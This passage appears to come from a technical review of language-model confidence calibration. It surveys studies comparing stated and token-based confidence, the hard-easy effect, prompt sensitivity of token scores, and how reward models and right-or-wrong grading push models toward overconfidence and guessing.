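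Tian and colleagues asked whether chatbots could do this without special training. They tested five models that developers had tuned on human feedback, using 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. Since most of the models did not reveal token probabilities, they estimated the probability of an answer from ten samples. These are the ECEs for ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5:

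| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Number with the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Number in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Words, converted by the survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Words, converted by past accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

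ChatGPT's and GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than their sampled probabilities on all three question sets. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for sampled probability. Claude 1's stated confidence was worse calibrated than its sampled probability on SciQ and TruthfulQA. Asking ChatGPT for four guesses cut its ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.065. But a measure of how accuracy improves as the least confident answers are removed rose only from 0.744 to 0.763, so asking for four guesses mostly lowered the stated confidence and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

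Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results with harder questions. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2 on eight datasets covering common sense, arithmetic, symbolic reasoning, law and ethics. Most of the stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. When the prompt simply asked for an answer and a confidence, average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and average AUROC from 0.51 to 0.63. Better prompts lowered the ECE, but none was best for every model and dataset, and AUROC stayed low. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school maths problems, it got 93.6% right and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its wrong answers couldn't be identified from its confidence because that was the same for every answer.

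### What newer models achieve

Those models are long out of date. *Confidence Bench* by ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) covers 15 newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its 200 multiple-choice questions are private, so no model can have trained on them. They fall into four groups of 50: spatial reasoning, exact calculation, single words from well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered the whole set three times and stated its confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question answered the set once, stating confidence in the same way.

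Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. The last column below gives accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the score each model would get if its stated confidence always equaled its overall accuracy.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
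| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. It tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the lowest Brier score, but more of its score came from accuracy. Its stated confidence improved on the constant by 0.040, compared with 0.079 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.103 for the volunteer, who was less accurate than either model.

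Five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who picks one of the four options at random and always states 25% confidence. This score is easy for a random guesser to get because answers that are wrong three times out of four are easy to predict. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than that baseline even though its confidence carries real information, since it did better than it would have by stating the same confidence every time. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also scored worse than the baseline, and they would have done better by stating one fixed confidence.

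Larger models scored better than smaller models in the same family and generation. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, but was slightly worse, at 0.121, with high effort. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models tested, had the worst score of all, and nearly all its confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

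On easier material, stated confidence can rank answers very well. When models gave a numerical confidence with each trivia answer, Meyer and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.956 and an ECE of 0.029 for DeepSeek Flash, and an AUROC of 0.937 and an ECE of 0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively. The errors also had to be checked by hand, because automatic marking had rejected four right answers from DeepSeek and three from Claude. In several cases the model had only phrased the answer differently from the answer key, and in one the key was wrong. Marking a right answer wrong makes the model look overconfident if it was sure of that answer.

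### Hard questions and easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following an analysis plan registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. This average combines cases of overconfidence and underconfidence. GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on logic puzzles from the law school admission test and got 36% right, but on reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam, it stated 79% and got 93% right.

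Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. People's overconfidence grows as questions get harder, and they become underconfident when questions are easy. How hard a question is depends on who is answering. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 97% of the same logic puzzles right with an average confidence of 82%, so it was underconfident on puzzles where GPT-4o was extremely overconfident.

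Logic puzzles and reading questions differ in more than difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It then guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. For a guess $k$, a margin of $r$ years, a person of sex $s$ and an age $a$ already reached, it is

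$$p(k,r \mid a,s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

where $q_i(s)$ is the chance that somebody who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance of living from $a$ to $i$. This makes it possible to compare each stated confidence with a true probability, without waiting for a large group of right and wrong answers.

With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the real probability of being correct was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Between those two points, confidence rose by only 0.56 percentage points for each point of accuracy. A straight line through them meets perfect calibration at about 66%, with the models overconfident below that level and underconfident above it. Any score that responds too weakly to difficulty will show this pattern,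 even if nothing biases the model towards overstating its confidence.

The models differed greatly in how much their confidence changed with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 gave much the same confidence whatever the margin, so its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the other six models. Some reasoning models may have been recalling the life tables, since an automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs and still had an ECE of 0.040, and the hard-easy effect remained among answers that seemed free of recall.

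### When stated confidence is too low

Models in these results are underconfident often enough that "language models are overconfident" is a poor summary. Michael and colleagues found that every model except the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was underconfident on SciQ and the SAT reading questions. On the reading questions, o3 stated an average confidence of 76% and was right 98% of the time.

Understated confidence can lead to unnecessary reviews. Suppose again that a doctor's review costs 1 unit and acting on a wrong answer costs 5, so the system acts only when confidence is at least 0.8. If answers are right 98% of the time, acting on them costs an average of 0.1 units each. But if the model states 76% confidence for all of them, the system sends them all to review, which costs ten times as much.

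*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) gave models the difficult task of naming the author of a story, a scientific paper, a peer review or a set of online comments. The Claude models were underconfident. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of its answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 0.4%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 5.1%, and its average confidence was 43% although it was right only 5% of the time.

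In *Confidence Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the questions about unknowable facts, strong models tended to state 25% confidence, the figure for a pure guess, but picked the right option more often than that, perhaps because the wrong options were less plausible than intended. These questions are openly about facts no model could have seen, so low confidence on them does not show that a model would also detect a missing fact that the question doesn't mention.

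Miscalibration sometimes comes from the format in which a model states its confidence. DeepSeek Flash was well calibrated when it gave a number with its trivia answers, but when Meyer and colleagues asked it to rate the same answers afterwards, its average confidence was 78% against an accuracy of 91%. The later ratings still separated correct answers from incorrect ones well, with an AUROC of 0.920. Hedging phrases can also make a model's confidence appear too low. In an example from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly chose looking into sunlight as a way to bring on a sneeze, and it gave the same answer each time it was asked. The scoring method still assigned the reply a low confidence because it contained phrases such as "I think".

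### Forecasting success before the work is done

An agent can estimate its chance of success before starting a long task, which would help its user decide whether to go ahead. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested overestimated its chances, though most ranked tasks by likelihood of success better than random guessing would. Newer and larger models generally didn't rank tasks any better, except among the Claude models.

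The hard-easy effect also appears in stated confidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models only the description of a command-line job and asked how likely they were to complete it. Predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of jobs, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the predictions fell by less than the success rates did.

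Seeing part of the work does not reliably make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), search agents halfway through a task stated an average confidence of 77% but succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65%, still about twice their success rate.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks and asked each for the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. When the models rated finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, but the real rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. The AUROCs were 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, slightly lower than for ratings made before the work began, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Three-quarters of the way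 through the work, Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident, predicting a success rate of 17%. Its confidence had dropped about as much on the tasks it completed as on those it failed, so the drop did little to distinguish them.

Telling the models to look for bugs before they rated the work lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. Platt scaling of the original ratings lowered it to 0.01, which is nearly perfect calibration, but left the AUROC at 0.58. With so little ranking ability, the corrected score is not much more informative than a constant 35%.

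In a study of open problems in mathematics, a model's stated confidence was less accurate as a probability but may have been better for ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each and then tried to prove or disprove them. The researchers excluded eight that already had solutions and five that they had not formulated properly, which left 87. The stated probabilities for these add up to about 54 expected successes. The model proved or disproved nine with computer-checked arguments. Nine is an upper limit on its successes because the researchers had not searched systematically for earlier solutions to each.

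| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from giving every conjecture a 50% chance. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, so a solved conjecture usually had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one. The 17 conjectures rated at 75% or more included four of the nine successes, a rate of 24%, compared with 7% for the other 70. Taken literally, the stated probabilities implied that most of the attempts would succeed, but using them to decide what to try first would still have worked better than picking at random.

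Murphy's split of the Brier score shows how much of the error a correction could remove. For the five bands in the table, REL is 0.267, RES is 0.010 and UNC is 0.093. Almost all the excess error is in REL, which can be removed by replacing each stated probability with the success rate of its band. That would lower the Brier score to about 0.083. A constant 10%, the overall success rate, would score 0.093, so the model's ranking helps only slightly. Even that small advantage is optimistic, because the correction is fitted to the same results it is tested on.

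The model was clearly overconfident on these 87 conjectures, though the way it chose them probably made this worse. It kept only problems it rated at 50% or more, which favours those it happened to rate too highly. It is much less clear that the conjectures it rated higher were more likely to be solved. Several conjectures can be solved with the same idea, so a single insight can produce two or three successes. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled related problems together, on a slightly larger set of 92, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance. They also did not hold effort constant, and if the model worked longer on the conjectures it rated highly, that alone could have made its ratings look better.

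## Why the comparison between the two scores depends on how they are read

Studies that compare stated confidence with token confidence disagree about which is better. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, found token confidence more accurate for ChatGPT and three other models. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on hard multiple-choice questions. They got the best results from a third method, in which a second model judged how much the wording of each reply hedged.

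These results conflict less than they seem to, because each paper measured "token confidence" differently. Tian and colleagues used the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. Ni and colleagues averaged over the tokens of a short answer, and Tao and colleagues averaged over a whole reply, including brief reasoning.

The stated scores also differed, because Ni and colleagues had the models add only "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. They turned token confidence into the same verdicts with a threshold fitted on a fifth of the questions. For Llama 2, the token verdict matched the correctness of the answer 73% of the time and the stated verdict 45%. But Llama 2 got only 30% of the questions right, so calling every answer uncertain would have matched 70% of the time. Fitting the threshold could adjust the token verdicts to that low accuracy, while the stated verdicts were not adjusted.

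### Scoring the same answer

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) sets out an "alignment rule" for comparing the two scores. The stated score, the token score and the correctness label must all refer to the same answer to the same question. Suppose a model answers "appendicitis" with 90% confidence, but the patient has ovarian torsion. The label is "wrong", and the token score must be the probability the model gave to "appendicitis", even though the answer key lists "ovarian torsion".

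Kim and Kang also scored the reference answers instead of the models' own. Under the prompt that had produced the models' answers, the mean token score fell from 0.73 to 0.27, but its AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. A model tends to give the reference answer a high probability when its own answer agrees with it, so this score is good at picking out correct answers. A deployed system can't compute it because it has no reference answers.

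### Changing only the text before the answer

A token's probability depends on everything that precedes it, so the same answer can get a different token score when the text before it changes. To find out how much this matters, Kim and Kang tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets: TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and a set of four MMLU subjects. Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had 734 to 1,155 questions. The models answered in free text, even where the original test was multiple-choice.

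Kim and Kang used a prompt from Tian and colleagues that had each model give a short answer and a probability in one reply. They then kept the answer, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, fed the answer back to the model after different texts, and took the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The bare context was the question and the word "Answer:", and the original context was the prompt that had produced the answer, followed by the label "Guess:".

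| Average over 20 settings | Stated score | Token score, bare context | Token score, original context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

Mean token confidence rose from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the original context, although the answers were the same. The average expected calibration error (ECE) barely changed, because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The token score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings in the bare context and above accuracy in all 20 in the original context. A mean confidence of 0.732 is close for a model that is right 75% of the time, but 0.149 is closer for one that is right 25% of the time. The original context gave the better-calibrated token score in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above 50%, and in none of the settings where accuracy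 was below 50%.

To compare the two kinds of confidence, Kim and Kang subtracted the token score's ECE from the stated score's ECE in each setting. This gap averaged 0.304 in size in the bare context. It changed by an average of 0.287 in the original context, almost as much as the gap itself. For AUROC, the gap averaged 0.145 in size and the change averaged 0.189. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 19 settings for ECE and 17 for AUROC.

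In 8 settings under each measure, whether stated confidence or the token score was better depended on the context, with intervals that excluded zero in both contexts. Stated confidence ranked answers better than the token score when the token score was read after a bare question (0.702 against 0.568), but worse when it was read in the original prompt (0.702 against 0.757).

The change in AUROC went the same way in all 20 settings, and rescaling the scores could not have caused it. Recalibration doesn't remove the problem either. When Kim and Kang fitted Platt scaling in the original context and applied it to scores from the bare context, the Brier score was 0.128 worse than with a correction fitted in the bare context. With the contexts swapped, it was 0.049 worse. A developer who rewrites the prompt therefore needs to refit any correction or threshold.

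### Which part of the prompt matters

Unlike the bare question, the original prompt includes an instruction to give a short guess, an output format and a request for a probability. Kim and Kang added these parts one at a time and again scored the same answers. The figures below are for the token score when the answer follows "Guess:".

| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
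| Question alone | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| With an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| Original prompt without the request for a probability | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| Full original prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The instruction to answer briefly made the largest difference, probably because a chatbot given only a question tends to reply in a full sentence. The probability that its reply starts with "Paris" then depends partly on how likely it is to start with "The capital" instead, which has nothing to do with whether Paris is correct. Asking for a probability raised the token score but hardly changed the ranking. Moving "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply also made little difference.

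It is therefore not enough for a study to report that its token scores came from a prompt without a confidence request, because the bare question and the short-answer instruction both fit that description. But moving from the short-answer instruction to the original context shifted the ECE gap by only 0.113 and the AUROC gap by 0.050, and no change in which score performed better was statistically clear.

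The multiple-choice results are consistent with this. Even the simpler prompt for those questions included an instruction to reply with only a letter. ECE shifted by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, though it shifted by as much as 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B on SciQ. AUROC shifted by 0.043 on average, which never changed which score was better.

Token scores are also higher in the prompt that produced the answer. Kim and Kang collected a second answer to each question using only the short-answer instruction. After a bare question, the two answers had nearly equal token scores, 0.149 for the first and 0.157 for the second. In the first answer's own prompt, the first scored 0.732 and the second 0.545. Some of this difference comes from selection, since the model wrote the first answer by picking the most probable token at each step in that prompt. The second answers had their best AUROC,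 0.775, in the prompt that produced them.

Four larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, showed shifts at least as large as those in the five main models. In base models, the shift was smaller and the original context improved the token score's AUROC in only 9 of 20 settings. But many base models did not follow the requested format, so Kim and Kang discarded most of the replies from three of the five.

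The rule for marking answers can matter as much as the prompt. The main results count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it. Excluding TruthfulQA, where almost no answers matched exactly, requiring an exact match lowered accuracy from 49% to 39%. This made the bare token scores look better calibrated, because they had been too low, and the stated scores look worse, because they had been too high. The ECE gap between them moved by 0.181. In the original context, where both scores were already too high, the gap moved by only 0.005.

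### Rating a supplied answer

Stated confidence is also sensitive to wording. Kim and Kang placed an answer they had chosen after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability, without telling it where the answer came from.

On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, the models gave the main form 11 percentage points more confidence than the first alternative, although both were correct. The main form also matched 77% of the models' own correct answers, while the alternative matched 18%.

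Correctness made less difference than that. Across all four datasets, the models gave the reference answer only 6 points more confidence than a wrong answer another model had given to the same question. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs and gave the wrong answer more in 22%. When Kim and Kang used the alternative form of the correct answer on TriviaQA, the wrong answer received 2 points more confidence than the correct one. The models could reject an absurd answer, giving only 18% confidence on average to a reference answer taken from a different question.

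On questions a model had answered incorrectly, it assigned its own answer about as much confidence as the correct answer, and 4 points more than it assigned another model's wrong answer. These confidence scores are a poor basis for having a model check answers from other sources, at least for models of this size.

### A low ECE with little information

Even when the prompt and answer are fixed, which score looks better can depend on the measure used. Alves and Vermeersch compared several scores for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 10,705 questions, about 98% of them from SQuAD. The stated score was a probability the model wrote along with its answer, and the token score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They also trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was correct from the model's internal state after it had written the answer. The last column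 gives the share of answers a filter could accept while keeping the accepted answers at least 90% accurate.

| Score | ECE | REL | RES | Brier | AUROC | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Token | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 72% |
| Trained classifier | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 86% |

The stated score has the best ECE of the three and the classifier the worst, but the order is reversed when they are ranked by usefulness to a gate. The model was right about 80% of the time, and most of its stated scores were close to that figure, so they were nearly calibrated but carried little information about whether a given answer was right. Platt scaling brought the ECE of all three down to about 0.01. Their Brier scores were then 0.15 for the stated score, 0.10 for the token score and 0.09 for the classifier, which ranks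 them in the same order as their resolution, with the classifier best.

The token score's advantage depended on which tokens Alves and Vermeersch counted. The model wrote its answer in a structured format along with a sentence of explanation. When they averaged the score over everything the model wrote, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.64. The whole-reply score that Tao and colleagues used may have been weakened in the same way.

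The comparison does not fully satisfy the alignment rule, because the two scores rate answers from different runs. Asking the model for a probability changed its output, so the stated scores needed a separate run. Accuracy was almost the same in both runs (80% and 81%), so using separate runs is unlikely to explain the AUROC difference of 0.23. On six other question sets, the difference was smaller but still clear, with an AUROC of 0.73 for the token score and 0.60 for the stated score.

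### Few distinct values

Gemma's stated scores took only 8 distinct values across more than 10,000 answers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, also used only 8 values when it labelled 872 film reviews as positive or negative. More than half of its scores were exactly 95%.

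A score with few distinct values allows few thresholds. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% accuracy required the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

How the curve is drawn can also change which score looks better. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of answers rejected and measured the area under the curve, where higher is better. Many researchers join the points with straight lines, which gives credit for thresholds that don't exist between the points. On average over four classification tasks, straight lines gave the stated score an area of 0.758 and the token score 0.723. With steps, which credit only real thresholds, the same answers and confidence values gave the stated score 0.713, while the token score stayed at 0.723.

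Where token probabilities are available, they can fill in the missing values. Instead of taking the written number at face value, Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged over the digits the model might have written:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units} = d)$$

The score can also be computed by weighting each possible digit by its probability. If the model writes "95" but the first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, the tens average 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87, and the score is 87 + 5 = 92. On the film reviews, this method produced 630 distinct values, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels. The ranking improved only slightly, with average AUROC rising from 0.661 to 0.670.

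Newer and larger models also repeat a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Beyond 0–100*. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. A model that uses few values can still rank its right answers above its wrong ones, since GPT-5.2 used only 21 values and had an AUROC of 0.88. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers slightly better than one from 0 to 100, by a measure from signal detection theory.

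### What a fair comparison has to report

Readers can't interpret a claim that one score is better calibrated without knowing how the researchers obtained both scores. Kim and Kang recommend reporting the prompt that produced the answer, the full text before the answer when the token score is read, the method of combining token probabilities, and the rule for marking answers correct. They also ask for AUROC alongside ECE, the ECE binning, and intervals for the difference between the scores. The results on repeated values are a good reason to also report the number of distinct values.

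Published comparisons differ in whether the prompt behind the probability-based score asks for confidence. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 scoring methods from 12 studies, and this prompt was clearly stated for 11 of the methods. Six of those prompts did not ask for confidence and five did.

No prompt gives a neutral reading of token confidence, so the choice of prompt should depend on how the score will be used. If a system is deciding whether to release its own answer, Kim and Kang advise reading the token score in the prompt that produced the answer. A system that checks answers from another source needs a threshold fitted on answers from that source.

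Most of this evidence comes from small open models answering short factual questions in English. Kim and Kang's main models have at most 9 billion parameters, and Alves and Vermeersch tested a single model with 2 billion. Researchers can't repeat the central experiment on a commercial model that hides its token probabilities. Kim and Kang did not test long answers, conversations of several turns, or models that reason before they answer, though people now use the strongest models in these ways.

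## How training produces overconfidence, and what further training corrects

Pretraining, the stage that creates a base model, tends to produce calibrated token probabilities. The loss on each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose "yes" follows a certain kind of passage a share $a$ of the time, and the model gives it a probability of $p$. The average loss is

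$$-a\log p - (1-a)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = a$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a more general version of this argument. If scaling a base model's probabilities up or down would bring them closer to the frequencies in its training text, it would also reduce the loss, so training should already have done it. They point to GPT-4's well-calibrated base model as support.

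A calibrated base model still makes errors. Birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their argument doesn't cover the confidence a model states in words. When "90% sure" appears in training text, it describes someone else's answer, so a model can learn to predict those words without tracking its own accuracy.

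### Reward models that favour high confidence

Many developers train chatbots on human preferences using a second model, the reward model, which learns to give higher scores to replies people prefer. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether stated confidence itself affects the rewards that reward models assign. They took pairs of replies in which one was known to be better and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. They also compared copies of the same reply that differed only in this score, so quality couldn't explain any difference in reward. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when the reply was the worse one of its original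 pair.

There is good evidence for this bias, but its effect on calibration is less clear. Leng and colleagues compared Llama3-8B before and after PPO on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. PPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of the twelve comparisons. On school maths with reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 1 in both cases, which suggests that the model stated nearly 100% confidence both before and after PPO, and that its calibration improved because it got more answers right.

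The prompts in that PPO run never asked for a confidence score, so the replies contained none for the reward model to reward. In another run, Leng and colleagues added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. ECE was then higher after PPO than before it in nine of the twelve comparisons. The bias seems to do most harm when the replies used in training include a confidence score.

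Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model to reward high confidence on the better reply of a pair and low confidence on the worse one. The other scores the reply without its stated confidence, then adjusts the reward depending on whether the model expressed high confidence in a reply that scored above the recent average. On CommonsenseQA, with direct answers, ECE was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted reward. AUROC stayed between 0.56 and 0.58, so the corrections lowered confidence without making it much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

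### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading leads models to guess when they could abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, then an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and has no idea about the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets about 10 of them right and scores 70, although it has also given 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

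$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above $t$. With a threshold of 0.8, a wrong answer costs 4 points. The model that guesses now scores 70 − 30 × 4 = −50, and the one that abstains still scores 60. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

This is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much benchmarks change the way developers train models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument also explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence, because right-or-wrong grading gives a guess the same score whether the model states 25% or 95% confidence.

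More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, and the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37.

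This apparent improvement could come from the model stating 100% every time. A model that does so has a Brier score equal to its share of wrong answers, and after training both were also 0.37. The AUROC of 0.50 fits the same explanation. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The reward neither favoured nor discouraged stating 100%. The base model's ECE of 0.53 also shows that stated confidence can be badly inflated before any training on preferences or rewards.

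### Confidence that hardly depends on the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, propose that models are overconfident because they largely ignore their own answer when rating their confidence in it. They sampled up to 30 answers to each question from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each answer, they computed the probability the model gave to each possible confidence rating. These distributions were almost identical for most pairs of answers to the same question. They also analyzed attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and found that the confidence rating drew less on the answer than on the question.

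Some of the similarity may be harmless, since two sampled answers can be different wordings of the same thing. But Kim and Kang found that models were only 6 percentage points more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, which also suggests that their confidence depends little on the answer. A larger problem is that ignoring the answer can't explain overconfidence by itself. A model that is right on 40% of certain questions could state 40% confidence in every answer to them and be perfectly calibrated.

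*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) suggests that models may be overconfident because they are suggestible. When a model has little information about a subject, the mere presence of a claim in the prompt raises its confidence in that claim. For example, a model that knows nothing about a certain person might give 60% confidence to a birth year of 1980 and also 60% to 1990. If it gave 60% to each of five incompatible answers, at most one could be right, so its average accuracy would be at most 20%.

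To test this, they had Qwen3-8B answer 1,000 trivia questions, then asked it separately whether its own answer and several rival answers were correct. They used the probability of "yes" as its confidence in each answer and added up the confidence across all the answers, giving less weight to those that overlapped. The mean and median totals were higher for questions the model had answered wrongly, as the hypothesis predicts. But many wrongly answered questions had totals near zero, which means the model had little confidence in any of the candidates, including its own answer. Suggestibility can therefore explain only some of the errors. The test also treats a wrong answer as a sign of missing knowledge, although a model can be wrong because it learned something false.

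The proposed remedy, DINCo, needs no training. It divides the confidence in an answer by the total for that answer and its rivals, if the total is above 100%. Suppose a doctor asks a model separately about three diagnoses, with no scan in the notes, and it gives 80% to appendicitis, 50% to ovarian torsion and 30% to a kidney stone. The total is 160%, so the corrected confidence in appendicitis is 50%. DINCo then averages this figure with a score based on agreement among sampled answers. Its ECE was lower than the next-best method's by an average of 0.099 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions.

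### What the activations show

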